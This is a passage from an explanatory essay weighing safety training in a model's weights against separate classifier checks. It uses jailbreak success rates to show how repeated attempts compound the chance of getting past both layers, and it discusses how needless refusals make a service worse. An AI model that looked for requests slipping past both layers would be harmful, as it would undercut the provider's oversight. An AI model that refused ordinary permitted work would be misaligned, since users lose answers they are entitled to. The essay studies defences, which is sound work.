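The check is equally good in both rows, but its apparent contribution falls by three-quarters because the prompt leaves fewer failures for it to catch. Better training would have the same effect. A statement such as "the check provides 18 points of compliance" is therefore true only for a particular model and prompt. A fair test would run all four combinations, and ideally repeat them for each new model.

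### Training the model or adding a layer

One argument for training good behaviour into the model comes from the contractor platforms, where the safety training remained in the model's weights when a setting turned off the classifiers. Training also applies to every conversation and to rules that have no classifier. It doesn't require a separate program, which can mistake a question about protein for a threat.

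Training can also improve, so the 86%, which comes from a model released in 2024, shouldn't be treated as fixed. For example, Guo and colleagues' training raised GPT-5-Mini's score against deliberate attacks to 88.2%.

The argument for an outside layer is that some failures remain after training. If each attempt had an independent 11.8% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 72% of the time. Attackers can easily retry, so a failure rate that would be excellent for ordinary users may be poor protection against attackers.

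Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting past a classifier. At a success rate of 4.4% per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 36% of the time. If logging is on, a separate check adds a record of the failed attempts, which lets the provider notice the person and close the account before the tenth.

A separate layer is also easier to change. Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by changing the classifier, without retraining the main model. The company can offer the same weights with different limits to the public and to vetted specialists, which would be awkward if the limits were part of the weights.

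*Constitutional Classifiers* compares layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. The comparison holds only to the extent that the layers fail on different requests. In both 2025 tests, the classifiers stopped around 95% of the attacks that had got past the model's training, so the two layers clearly had different weaknesses at the time. Attackers who study both layers will look for requests that get through both.

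For dangerous help, the argument for using both training and a check seems sound to the extent that one failure could be serious enough to justify many needless refusals. The argument applies poorly to a word limit. Refusing thousands of good answers to catch a few that are too long would make a service worse, so a length check would have to make almost no errors or repair the answer instead of blocking it.

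### Instructions without an on-and-off test

All of these comparisons concern rules against giving dangerous help. None tests whether adding a check to a deployed product makes more of its answers match the requested length, format, tone, language or scope.

The nearest equivalents are the simulation by Wen and colleagues, which tested a company-policy checker but not in a product, and eBay's comparison of payment disputes, which didn't isolate the effect of the checks.

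GOV.UK Chat would be a good place to measure how much the check adds to compliance, since its check covers tone and unsuitable advice. The Government Digital Service could take a random sample of past questions and record each first draft and the check's verdict on it. People could then judge the drafts without seeing the verdicts. The share of drafts rejected would be the most that the check could add to compliance. Comparing the verdicts with people's judgments would show how many rejections were right and how many bad drafts the check had missed.
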